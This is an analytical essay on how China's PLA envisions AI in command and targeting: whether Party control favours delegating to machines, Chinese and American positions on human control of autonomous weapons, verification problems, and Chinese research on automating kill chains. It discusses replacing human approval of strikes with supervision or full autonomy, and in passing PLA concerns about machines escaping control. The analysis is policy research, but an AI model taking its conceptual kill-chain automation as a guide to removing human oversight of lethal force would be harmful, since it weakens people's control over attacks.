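Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, examined all of the roughly 370 military theory articles that PLA Daily published in 2023. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025) reports that 132 of them dealt with intelligentization and that military decision-making was the application they discussed most. Some writers expected AI first to advise commanders, then to draft whole operational plans and finally to dominate decisions throughout a battle.

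Takagi fears a repetition of the mistake made by Giulio Douhet, the Italian theorist who argued in the 1920s that bombers alone could break an enemy's will. Takagi writes that no country surrendered in the Second World War because of strategic bombing alone, and that defenders developed radar and anti-aircraft guns. Some of the Chinese reasoning he reports looks careless. One argument cites AI's high scores on the American bar examination and other tests as a reason to expect it to outdo most commanders. But an examination has set answers and, unlike war, no enemy supplying false information.

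The best reply comes from Takagi's own evidence. The same newspaper discussed biased training data, enemy deception, machines that escape control and unintended first strikes, and he concludes that the PLA is "deeply aware" of AI's limits. PLA theorists are preparing for a kind of war they expect future systems to make possible. Takagi compares this with the German theory of armoured warfare, which officers developed in the 1920s, when tanks were still primitive. In 1940 it helped Germany defeat France, which had more and better tanks. AI has also improved greatly since 2023, so objections based on what ChatGPT could not do then are now much weaker. Deception remains a problem because an opponent can also use better AI to deceive.

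If the software performs worse than expected, officers in a force that has kept human approval can reject more of its recommendations and accept the delay. A force that has already cut layers of command, as Sheng, Liang and Song propose for their second stage, might no longer have enough trained people to resume making the decisions themselves.

### Party control and delegation to machines

Foreign analysts disagree about whether the Party's insistence on controlling its army makes delegation to machines more likely or less. U.S. Army intelligence analysts take the view that it makes delegation more likely in *Operational Environment 2024-2034* (2024), a forecast by the Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC). They write that China's leaders worry about corruption, especially in the lower ranks, and want to replace the individual soldier's decisions with "machine-driven guidance" as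 far as possible. They give no source for this. Elsewhere, they write that the PLA is reforming military education to produce adaptable and creative leaders, which would be odd if machines were to make most of the decisions.

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul made a more cautious version of the argument in Foreign Affairs in March 2026. Lim reports their suggestion that the leadership does not fully trust the chain of command and may look to decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. By then, Xi's purges had removed much of the experience at the top. Lim writes that after the defence ministry announced investigations of two more senior officers in January 2026, five of the six members Xi had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 were gone, including the chief of the Joint Staff Department.

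Distrust of commanders is a plausible motive for adopting AI, but the evidence is circumstantial, and PLA publications offer little direct support. CNA found no article that proposed AI as a remedy for the failings that cast doubt on officers' professionalism, and Lim found almost no support for replacing commanders. However, an officer could hardly write in the Central Military Commission's own newspaper that the commission's chairman distrusts his commanders. The Takshashila Institution did find PLA writers treating AI as a quick way to make up for their lack of combat experience, which may be because inexperience is easier to admit than unreliability.

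PLA units have a political commissar beside the commander. According to T2COM's *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a U.S. Army study, the two share responsibility for making operations conform to the Party's directives. Larry Wortzel, a retired U.S. Army colonel, told The Washington Times (2025) that this dual structure "may hinder rapid AI decision making". If both must agree on each strike, a machine that finds the target in seconds will save little time.

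But Wortzel also gives reasons for the first view. In *The PLA and Mission Command* (2024), he contrasts Chinese practice with mission command, under which a superior sets the aim and subordinates choose how to achieve it. In 2022, four PLA officers wrote sympathetically about mission command. They quoted Engels, Mao and Xi, and Wortzel believes they did so to protect themselves from criticism. He thinks Xi prefers a force that follows central orders and relies on automated decisions, and he expects this preference to cause conflict between the Party system and officers who want more initiative.

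The two views can be reconciled, because software applies the rules that headquarters wrote and leaves a distrusted lieutenant no discretion. A commissar could help approve those rules before the battle without having to agree to each shot. For much the same reason, Dahm rejects the common view that the PLA could not function without constant central direction. PLA planners, Dahm argues, believe they can build command into the plan.

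Recent writing on human commanders follows a similar pattern. Tang describes PLA Daily essays from February 2025 and June 2026 that call for front-line officers to choose their own methods within limits set by regulation. The essays appeared despite the purges and other articles that stressed approval from above. Tang sees the PLA moving back and forth between political control and the need for officers who can act. Rules written in advance allow some speed and some control, whether they apply to an officer or a machine.

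But they do not let leaders in Beijing change their minds at the last moment. A leader who wanted to spare an American ship for diplomatic reasons would need a working link to the weapon about to attack it. The exceptions that Yuan, Gao and Zhang propose suggest one compromise, in which machines could decide when to shoot down incoming missiles while people kept approval of politically dangerous strikes. No published order confirms that the PLA has adopted this compromise.

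If distrust of officers does drive automation, the PLA will gain more from it in targeting, such as hunting for a launcher, than in planning a campaign. Lim points out that planning software relies on officers' reports about readiness, supplies and personnel, and officers who fear a purge have reason to falsify them. *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025), from the American research institute FPRI, contains a similar warning about subordinates who filter intelligence to suit their leaders. Targeting software relies mainly on sensors, so it is less exposed to such distortion.

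## Legal and diplomatic texts: what China and others have promised about human control

Some PLA theorists accept that officers may eventually supervise strikes instead of approving them. Chinese diplomats tell other governments that weapons must always stay under human control. A Chinese official can defend both positions because the diplomatic papers call for people to be able to stop a weapon but don't call for someone to approve each strike.

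China sets out its position mainly at talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapons there since 2017. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

### The five features China listed in 2018

In April 2018 China's delegation submitted a position paper that described lethal autonomous weapons by five features. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on UN meetings, recorded them at the time, and Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, quotes the paper's wording. The features are:

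1. Lethality. The weapon can kill.
2. Autonomy. No person intervenes or exercises control at any point while the weapon carries out its task.
3. Impossibility of termination. Once the weapon has started, no one can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate effect. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. Evolution. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

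China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) called weapons with all five features "unacceptable" and proposed that countries ban them by treaty, as they did with blinding lasers. "Acceptable" weapons could be highly autonomous as long as they remained under human control, could be suspended at any time and complied with the law of armed conflict. Each government would decide how to regulate them.

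The ban covers only weapons that have all five features, so a weapon that lacks any one of them falls outside it. China calls the list open-ended, but adding a sixth required feature would narrow the ban further.

In the same paper, China divides the "killing chain" into observation, orientation, decision and action, the four steps of Boyd's loop. It argues that autonomy at some of these steps need not make a weapon indiscriminate, and that a general ban could weaken legitimate defences. This is a fair objection to banning everything autonomous, since a drone harms nobody by finding its own way home. But it does not explain why a ban should cover a weapon that no one can stop only if the weapon is also indiscriminate and self-improving.

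### Three strikes under the Chinese test

The ban would cover very little, as three ways of attacking a missile launcher show. In an approved strike, software finds the launcher and an officer authorizes the missile. In a supervised strike, the software fires after ten seconds unless the officer vetoes it. In the third case, headquarters releases twenty drones that choose their own targets, but it can recall them by radio.

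| Feature | Approved strike | Supervised strike | Swarm that can be recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention or control | No | No | Arguable |
| No way to terminate | No | No | No |
| Kills regardless of target | No | No | No |
| Learns beyond human expectations | No | No | Possibly, if it learns in use |
| Would the ban apply? | No | No | No |

It is debatable whether the swarm has the second feature, because a person could intervene but may take no part in any of its attacks. Either way, the ban does not cover the swarm, because it can be recalled.

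If the same drones fly beyond radio range, no one can intervene or recall them. They might also learn as they fly. The ban would still not apply, because they attack only what they classify as launchers and so are not indiscriminate in the Chinese sense. They would not be "acceptable" either, because people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. The Chinese proposal has no rule for weapons that fit neither category.

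Kania points out that an indiscriminate weapon would already violate the law of armed conflict, and that no military seems to want a weapon it cannot stop, so the proposed ban would prohibit almost nothing that is lawful today. Gerald Mako reaches a similar conclusion in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), written for the Lieber Institute, a centre at the U.S. Military Academy that studies the law of war. Mako thinks that China's position fits human supervision better than human approval of every targeting decision, and that it did not change during the 2025 talks.

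China's condition for "acceptable" weapons is more demanding than its ban. Taken literally, the requirement that people can suspend a weapon "at any time" would rule out many ordinary missiles, which no one can call back after launch. Every autonomous weapon would also need a supervisor. But China sets no minimum time for the supervisor to intervene, so an officer with half a second to press a button might technically satisfy the condition.

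### From a call for a treaty to an abstention

On 13 April 2018, the Chinese delegation called for a new protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It told the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that wants a treaty, that the ban should not cover development or production. Under such a ban, a country could build and stockpile these weapons as long as it did not use them. According to CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), that same day the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. The contest was consistent with the delegation's proposal, which allowed development.

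China's support for a treaty has also varied. In 2016 it favoured a binding protocol. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, noted that China's position paper of April 2018 left this out. The Chinese delegation nevertheless called for a ban days later. In October 2019 Chinese diplomats again argued for a binding agreement, to prevent "automated killing by machines". By 2024 they wanted one only "when conditions are ripe". According to Mako's Lieber Institute article, this means after countries have agreed on definitions and scope. Countries have argued about definitions for years, so China can support a treaty in principle without expecting to sign one soon.

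The position paper that China submitted in December 2021 covered military AI in general. Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, told Xinhua (2021) that it was the country's first proposal on regulating the military uses of AI, from research to deployment and use. The South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* quotes Li as opposing the use of AI "to seek absolute military superiority". This principle is hard to apply to a targeting network, because the owner can always describe the network's speed as necessary for defence.

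China's two most recent full statements are both dated 27 November 2025. In its *Working paper* (2025) for the weapons convention, China asks that military AI comply with the law and keep "collateral casualties" to a minimum, and calls for a balance between humanitarian concerns and "legitimate military security needs". The government's arms-control white paper, its first in twenty years, covers military AI in similarly general terms. Neither document sets a rule on who must approve a strike.

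Three weeks earlier, on 6 November, a UN General Assembly committee had voted on a resolution urging the experts to finish the elements of a possible agreement. According to the Lieber Institute, 156 countries supported it, the United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. By abstaining, China avoided both opposing a popular resolution and endorsing a timetable.

### What the American directive requires

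The American rule is public and more detailed, but it does not require human approval either. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that a supervisor can override. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, where waiting for approval could be fatal.

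In the launcher hunt, an officer might exercise "appropriate" judgment by approving the missile, or by choosing an empty stretch of desert, checking that the software works there and releasing drones for an hour. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Mako and Aasim Al-Thani write that a system that shoots down drones in a dangerous area may need less human input at the moment of firing than a munition circling over a city. They interpret the directive as requiring that people can intervene and override a weapon when necessary. That is a sensible interpretation, but the definition itself leaves room for weapons that no one can override.

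American diplomats defend this flexibility abroad. At the March 2026 talks, more than 70 countries supported a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The American delegation rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It argued that existing law already demands judgment where it matters, that fixed standards could handicap a force against less scrupulous opponents, and that commanders remain accountable in any case. The last argument is the weakest, because holding a commander responsible after a strike does not give that commander more time to prevent it.

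The rule does not seem to have changed in 2025 or the first half of 2026. Mako and Al-Thani, writing for the Lieber Institute in May 2026, still treat the 2023 version as current. Two months later, Tan (2026) called for updated definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Meanwhile, in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Pentagon refused additional contractual restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and insisted on "any lawful use".

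Pressure for a revision may grow. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in autumn 2026, and an internal memo then set near-term deadlines for working out the details (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### The nuclear exception

The United States and China have come closest to a shared rule on human control in the case of nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use these weapons. Their statement was political, and no treaty or inspections support it.

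An American rule from the same year is more specific. DiNapoli notes that the White House prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decision. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, so a president could comply with it by deciding personally, even after relying on an AI system's false warning of an attack.

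Conventional strikes fall outside both rules, even though some could lead to nuclear escalation. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If American drones were hunting conventional launchers under human supervision, they might destroy one with a nuclear warhead because the software could not tell the difference. Beijing might conclude that Washington was attacking its nuclear force. That would bring both countries' leaders closer to using nuclear weapons, even though humans would still control that decision.

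### Two attempts at agreement in 2026

In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit in A Coruña, Spain, on the responsible military use of AI. Only 35 endorsed its declaration, which affirmed human responsibility for weapons that use AI. China and the United States did not endorse it, although it was not binding.

The weapons convention's review conference in Geneva that November was a more serious attempt. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a clear majority first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which meant countries still disagreed on them. In the early hours of Saturday, 21 November, the draft still called on countries to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected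 to both phrases, and by 3:30 neither was left in the draft.

The countries finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle what it would contain or whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition. Løvold does not mention China among the countries that weakened the text. Under the consensus rule, other countries' objections were enough to block a treaty, so China's absence from Løvold's account is poor evidence that it wanted one.

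### What the law of armed conflict asks

Without a new treaty, supervised weapons remain subject to the same law as other weapons. The main rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. China is a party to the protocol, and although the United States is not, its military accepts the three principles that matter most here.

- Distinction: an attacker may aim only at combatants and military objects. A missile launcher is a lawful target, and a civilian fuel truck normally is not.
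- Proportionality: an attacker must not strike if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage it anticipates. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire may justify a risk that destroying an empty one would not.
- Precautions: an attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. It must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

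These rules do not require a human to be in the loop or on it. They govern what an attacker must check and whom it may harm. The Protocol places the duty to verify targets on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who could be at headquarters the day before. An officer may break the law by approving a strike after a one-second glance, but may comply with it when releasing a well-tested weapon against warships in an empty sea.

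The rules still make some forms of supervision hard to defend. Suppose headquarters judges at midnight that an area is free of civilians, but at 03:00 a family shelters beside the launcher. The drones still have their original instructions, even though the expected harm has changed. An officer who sees the family must call off the attack. A supervisor with a clear picture and a minute to act could do so, but one with two seconds probably could not. The duty to cancel is therefore a strong legal argument for a veto that works in practice. It helps less in deciding whether approval should be compulsory, because the Protocol requires only feasible precautions, and governments disagree about what is feasible at machine speed.

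### Should approval be compulsory?

One advantage of requiring human approval is that the weapon does not fire if the radio link breaks or the officer is confused. Approval also places a person's judgment close to the moment of attack, when information is most current. DiNapoli cites Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal, who held that the last person in the chain is legally expected to judge whether the strike is proportionate. If the strike goes wrong, an investigator also knows whom to question first.

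The usual objection to requiring human approval is that it takes too long. This is convincing for a ship under attack by thirty missiles, whose crew may have only seconds, but less so for a strike on a headquarters or a parked vehicle, where an attacker who waits may miss an opportunity but will seldom be killed. A treaty could require human approval for attacks on people, vehicles and buildings, and allow human supervision alone for defence against incoming missiles. A drone that is searching for targets would be harder to classify, and governments would argue over what counts as defence.

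Approval can also become a formality, as accounts of the war in Gaza suggest. This is the best argument for requiring "meaningful human control" without requiring approval of every shot. The phrase has no agreed definition, but its supporters generally want people to understand the weapon, restrict where and against what it may operate, and be able to step in. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has recommended human supervision and limits on targets, duration, area and scale. It would also ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the November conference, the ICRC urged countries to act now to preserve human control.

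DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for targeting and to secure it at several stages, from design to use. He fears that focusing on the loop distracts from the earlier stages and tempts officials to "slap a human in". The loop terms are hard to apply to his example of the US Air Force's planned robot wingmen, in which a pilot would direct a formation of uncrewed aircraft by "calling plays", as a coach does in American football. Some people would describe that pilot as on the loop, but a former NATO secretary general considers someone who only gives the initial order to be out of it.

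This standard's weakness is that almost any government can claim to meet it. Chinese diplomats already say that weapons must stay under human control, and a rule requiring human approval would hold China to a more definite commitment. The best rule would probably combine the two by requiring approval for most strikes and specifying what the approving officer must know. It would also be the hardest to negotiate, since the United States rejects even the words "human control" and China prefers that each country set its own measures.

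### Can anyone check?

If China and the United States signed a treaty requiring human approval for every strike on a vehicle, inspectors could visit a missile battery and see consoles, officers and a button marked "approve", but they would not know what the battery does if nobody presses the button. Kania observes that no one can readily judge a weapon's level of autonomy from its appearance. Changing one line of software could turn human approval into supervision, where the battery fires unless a human vetoes the strike, and a second change could remove the veto.

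During the Cold War, American and Soviet negotiators could limit missiles partly because missiles are large, slow to build and visible to satellites. A software setting that requires an officer's approval before a weapon fires has none of these properties. Inspectors could disconnect the officer's console during a test and see whether the weapon fires, but they would learn only how it was set that day. A software update could change the setting in every battery at once on the first night of a war. Reading the full code would tell inspectors more, but neither military would allow it because the code would also show an enemy how to deceive the weapon.

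Records offer a better chance of checking human control afterwards. A weapon could log when it detected a target, what the officer saw and when the officer approved. Investigators could then tell a considered decision from one made in half a second. However, the party under suspicion would own the log, and investigators would need access to it and proof that nobody had altered it.

For now, governments mostly check their own compliance. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires China to review whether new weapons are lawful. Mako writes for the Lieber Institute that Beijing reveals very little about these reviews and other major powers are similarly secretive. A review may also miss later changes. If the PLA approved a battery with a human in the loop and later changed its default setting, the PLA itself would decide whether the battery needed a new review.

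A treaty can still influence behaviour without inspectors. Countries have largely respected the protocol on blinding lasers, which China cites as a model, even though it has no inspection system. But blinding lasers offered little military advantage, so countries lost little by giving them up. Replacing human approval with supervision offers the speed that PLA theorists want most, and each side would have reason to suspect that the other had made the switch.

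## Engineering papers: how AI is meant to shorten the kill chain

The time the PLA could save by replacing human approval with supervision depends on how long the other steps between detection and impact take. Chinese engineers have published work on almost every step, and two American reviews from 2026 cover much of it.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, an American research organization, reviews more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 academic journals and in news media such as PLA Daily. The reviewers built up the list of journals as they went, adding those in which PLA researchers often publish, and searched the news media by keyword.

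The reviewers conclude that the PLA's research on AI concentrates on kill chains. Their choice of journals may partly explain this, because it includes *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Command Information Systems and Technology*, which would be expected to publish little else. They argue that the sample is representative because its themes match the PLA's declared aims, but this reasoning is somewhat circular. They could read only the abstracts of many articles. The articles were also too recent to have gathered many citations, so the reviewers could not tell which ones were influential.

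The other review, by CNA (2026) for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, covers Chinese writing on "kill processes". Many of the writers, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute, are affiliated with China's military and national security apparatus. They closely follow American projects such as Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which aims to connect the sensors and weapons of all the American services. CNA finds that they often define China's needs relative to the United States, arguing that the PLA should be able to close its kill chain faster than American forces can close theirs. This requirement tightens whenever American forces speed up. When a Chinese analyst explains an American concept, it can be hard to tell whether the analyst is describing an opponent or proposing a plan for the PLA, which limits what these writings can show about Chinese intentions.

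### What AI does at each step

Wang and colleagues sort much of the research by the stage of the kill chain it addresses. In the hunt for a missile launcher, AI would do the following.

1. Find: software scans drone pictures and radar signals, work that analysts now do at screens. Chinese papers deal with small objects in images taken from drones, with enemy jamming and with the operating modes of enemy radars. The saving is largest when sensors collect more than the analysts can look at, because pictures no longer wait in a queue.
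2. Classify: software compares the vehicle with known types, as an analyst would with reference photographs. The comparison takes seconds, but if the picture is poor, the force still has to wait for another sensor.
3. Track: software keeps a camera on the vehicle in place of an operator. This saves time mainly by preventing a loss, after which the search would have to start again.
4. Predict intent: an algorithm estimates what the target is about to do, which is normally an experienced officer's judgment. Four researchers at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University worked on this for uncrewed systems, where the task includes telling a reconnaissance drone from an attack drone or a decoy. The force gains time because it can act before the target's behaviour makes its purpose plain, but for the same reason it may attack something harmless.
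5. Match weapon to target: software compares the available missiles and aircraft, in place of staff who ask each unit what it has left and work out which weapon would do. This saves both the calls and the calculations.
6. Decide: a decision-support system lays out the options and the damage each would probably cause. It replaces the work of preparing a briefing. The officer still needs time to think about the options.
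7. Strike: software plans the missile's path and steers it in the last seconds, in place of a fixed flight plan or an operator's corrections. This makes a hit on a moving vehicle more likely but hardly shortens the flight.
8. Assess: software compares images from before and after the strike, which an analyst would otherwise do. The time saved helps with a second strike, not the first.

Some of the delay occurs between steps. A satellite picture held by one service may have to reach another service's missile unit, and the two may use different systems. Chinese researchers therefore also work on combining data from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and on communication links with more bandwidth and less delay. Wang and colleagues take the amount of work on communications as a sign that the problem remains unsolved.

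Faster detection can also create work further along the chain. Suppose an area contains 10,000 vehicles, ten of which are launchers, and the software classifies 99 per cent correctly. It will probably flag all ten launchers, along with about 100 trucks and buses. An officer who has to examine all 110 will use up much of the time the software saved. A second algorithm could remove the false alarms, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

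### Matching weapons to targets

Researchers were working on how to match weapons to targets long before the current interest in AI. Engineers call this problem weapon-target assignment, and Li Mengjie and colleagues (2023) describe it in a review as a basic topic in military operations research. In the usual version, each target has a value and each weapon has some probability of destroying each target. The software searches for the assignment that destroys the most value on average.

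Suppose a launcher is worth 10 points and a radar 4. Missile A has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the launcher and a 90 per cent chance of destroying the radar. Missile B's chances are 50 and 60 per cent. Firing A at the launcher and B at the radar destroys 10.4 points' worth of targets on average (8 plus 2.4). Swapping them destroys 8.6. Firing both at the launcher destroys 9, because there is a 10 per cent chance that both fail. Staff can work this out by hand, but with 20 missiles and ten targets there are 100 billion billion possible assignments. Software can find a good one quickly, though not always the best.

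The result depends heavily on the values. If headquarters raises the launcher's value to 100 points, firing both missiles at it scores 90 points and splitting them scores 82.4, so no missile is left for the radar. Whoever sets the values has therefore made part of the targeting decision, perhaps days before an officer approves the strike.

Real targets also affect one another. For example, a launcher may be useless once the radar that guides its missiles is gone. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2025), whose lead author works for the state-owned electronics group CETC, argue that future targets will be too numerous and too closely connected for traditional selection methods. They compare six types of method and recommend simulations to check the supposed connections between targets.

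### The "order dispatch" model

In January 2025 Gao Kai and Chen Liang, of an air-defence brigade in the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, proposed a way to use such software across a whole force. They call it "order dispatch" (订单派单), a phrase familiar from ride-hailing, where a passenger requests a car and the company's software picks the driver.

A conventional strike plan names the battery or aircraft that will attack each target. Gao and Chen would instead issue "real-time target lists" (translation by Wang and colleagues) without choosing the weapons in advance. Software would estimate how well each platform could hit each target, assign the strikes and connect the units involved. If an army drone found a launcher and a navy ship had the best-placed missile, the request would not have to go up the army's chain of command and down the navy's. *Task order filing generation algorithm based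 on multidimensional association rules* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2025) examines how commercial dispatch algorithms could allocate combat tasks.

The ride-hailing analogy fails in one respect, because the PLA has no record of strikes comparable to the data from millions of trips that a ride-hailing company can use to correct its software.

Gao and Chen want the system to end by "autonomously closing the kill chain". That phrase leaves no obvious place for human approval, although an officer could still approve either the target list or each assignment of a weapon to a target. Approving the list would be much faster because one decision would cover many strikes, but the officer would not know which weapon the software would choose, when it would arrive or who would be nearby.

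A PLA Daily essay of December 2026 by Zhang Long, Zhu Lianhong and Chen Xin goes further by proposing to remove the central dispatcher. Headquarters would publish targets as a list of tasks. Each unit would weigh its own condition, the effort of moving and its chance of survival, then compare its result with those of the other units. The best-placed unit would "claim" (认领) the target, and if the enemy destroyed that unit, another would take over.

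People would still supply the intent, the value of each target and the limits on acceptable cost. Software would turn a commander's rough intent into detailed tasks, with limits on where units may move and when they must keep radio silence. Within those limits, units could change their methods without asking for approval. The system would adjust other units' plans only when a local problem threatened the wider mission. Authority is again delegated in advance, but here the rules also determine which units attack which targets.

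### Why a kill web is harder to break

Both versions of order dispatch depend on several platforms being able to do the same job, which is also the idea behind a kill web. *Concept of Future Intelligent Kill Web*, a Chinese engineering paper, argues that a single weapon system and its kill chain will struggle in a fast, intense war between great powers. Writing in PLA Daily in October 2026, Wang Jun and Yan Zhensheng describe cheap uncrewed platforms that take over for one another when the enemy destroys some or cuts a link.

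Simple probability shows the advantage. Suppose, as an invented example, that a strike needs a sensor, a relay, a command post and a launcher, and each has an 80 per cent chance of surviving an attack.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one complete route survives |
|---|---|
| One chain | 41% |
| Two separate chains | 65% |
| A web with two of each, where any sensor can work with any relay, command post and launcher | 85% |
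| The same web with only one command post | 71% |

If one of two separate chains loses its sensor and the other loses its launcher, both fail. In a web with the same number of parts, the surviving sensor can still work with the surviving launcher.

The last row quantifies Sheng, Liang and Song's argument against depending on one headquarters. PLA planners could avoid this dependence by letting software approve strikes. They could also let officers at several posts approve them, which would restore the 85 per cent and keep a person in the loop.

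These calculations assume that the parts fail independently, and AI makes independent failure less likely. Zhang, Zhu and Chen want to load every unit with the same trained model before a battle, including the rules of engagement and the features of likely targets. Units that had lost contact would still rank threats in much the same way. But a decoy that deceived one would probably deceive them all, so having more units would not help. The units are also supposed to coordinate in radio silence by watching one another with optical and infrared sensors. An officer at headquarters who has no link to them cannot veto a strike.

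### Where the minutes go: an invented example

Suppose AI makes detection, identification and weapon matching ten times faster in a strike on one launcher. Approval still takes a minute, and the missile flies no faster than before. These figures are invented.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 240 s | 24 s |
| Identification | 300 s | 30 s |
| Weapon matching | 600 s | 60 s |
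| Approval | 60 s | 60 s |
| Launch and flight | 300 s | 300 s |
| Total | 1,500 s | 474 s |

AI speeds up three steps tenfold, but the whole strike becomes only about three times faster. Even if those three steps took no time, the strike would still take 360 seconds.

The officer's approval still takes 60 seconds, but the total time before launch has fallen from 1,200 seconds to 174. Approval's share of that time has therefore risen from 5 per cent to 34 per cent, which makes it look much more like an obstacle.

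If a 60-second veto window replaced approval, the strike would still take 474 seconds, because the machine would wait the full 60 seconds for a veto before firing. Approval could even be faster, because an officer who was satisfied after 20 seconds could release the missile at once. But supervision ensures that the missile leaves on time if the officer hesitates or the link fails.

Cutting the veto window to ten seconds would reduce the total to 424 seconds, and so would requiring the officer to approve within ten seconds. Both save 50 seconds by giving the officer less time to think. Supervision is faster when there are many targets at once, because forty veto windows can run at the same time, while one officer has to approve forty targets one by one.

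A commander could also save the minute and keep human approval by having the officer review the target while the software chooses a weapon. Each step takes 60 seconds, so the total would fall to 414 seconds. But the officer would approve before knowing which weapon the software had picked and how much harm it might do nearby. If the missile could receive orders in flight, the officer could review the strike after launch and call it off. That would be supervision rather than approval, and it would fail if the enemy jammed the link.

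The effect of the officer's one-minute approval depends on how long the launcher stays in place. If it stays for ten minutes, the AI-assisted strike arrives with 126 seconds to spare, and the officer could take three minutes to decide without losing the target. Removing approval would change the result only if the launcher left between 414 and 474 seconds after the search began. Some launchers will leave in that minute, but a commander could gain more by shortening other steps. Halving the time for launch and flight, for example, would save 150 seconds.

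Hao Fei, Shao Huiwen and Wang Lili made a similar point in PLA Daily in March 2021. They proposed hypersonic missiles to shorten the time a weapon takes to reach its target, and weapons that circle near a likely target or hide close to it until needed. Such weapons would increase the pressure on the human who approves the strike. If launch and flight took only 30 seconds, the whole strike would take 204 seconds, and removing the approval step would cut that by almost a third.

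### Can AI make the decision too?

Hao, Shao and Wang insisted that people must decide whether, when and how to carry out a precision strike on an important target. AI would speed up the work after that decision. But in the same essay they would let a circling weapon identify and strike a target by itself. The two positions are consistent only if deciding to send the weapon counts as deciding on the strike.

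Wang and colleagues also separate perception from decision, for technical reasons. They consider existing AI well suited to observing and orienting, such as detecting and classifying targets, but less suited to tactical decisions. They argue that such decisions require robust "world models", meaning internal models of physics, cause and effect, and the ethical and social risks of an action. They expect automating the decision steps will probably take a "step change" in the quality of AI, although they accept that current systems can handle some clear-cut cases, such as a missile approaching a warship on the open sea.

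American experience fits this division. According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, a targeting and decision-support program, several years ago to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the war with Iran, promised that people would always make the final decision to shoot. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco regard AI as largely untapped for other kinds of military decisions.

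The technical argument has weakened since RAND's reviewers made it. They were describing the language models of late 2025, which they called limited and brittle. By December 2026 the leading models work as agents for long periods and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Such a model might well be able to draft a good fire plan. But an agent that writes software can usually run its program and try again if it fails, which is impossible with a missile strike.

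Perception is also much easier to check than judgment. Engineers can test a classifier on thousands of photographs of vehicles they have already identified. They have no similar set of correct answers for whether destroying a launcher justifies endangering a family sheltering beside it. The case for leaving that decision to a person now depends less on what AI is unable to do and more on the difficulty of checking whether it decided well.

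### The weaknesses PLA authors admit

Chinese researchers are fairly open about what could go wrong. The main technical problem in the articles that Wang and colleagues reviewed is a shortage of real data, especially on air combat and underwater targets. Researchers propose collecting more data, standardizing measurements so that systems can share data, building algorithms that learn from a few examples, and producing synthetic data. Synthetic data is limited, however, because a simulation includes only the enemy tricks its programmers thought of.

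The shortage of data also limits what the papers can show. Most of them present concepts or simulations, in which an algorithm may perform well because the test resembles its training. On speeding up the OODA loop and coordinating many machines, Wang and colleagues found "only conceptual discussions" in PLA publications and no published results from practical use. By contrast, PLA units across China have reported using AI in their warehouses. Secrecy may partly explain this difference, since the PLA has less reason to hide how it stores spare parts. There are signs of practical work on combat systems outside PLA publications. For example, Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025) describes a system by the Chinese arms maker Norinco that assigns strikes.

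PLA authors also worry about the software's users. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, points out that a model cannot take responsibility, so its users have to ask suitable questions, understand its limits and establish who is accountable. Other authors propose standard courses and a library of worked cases.

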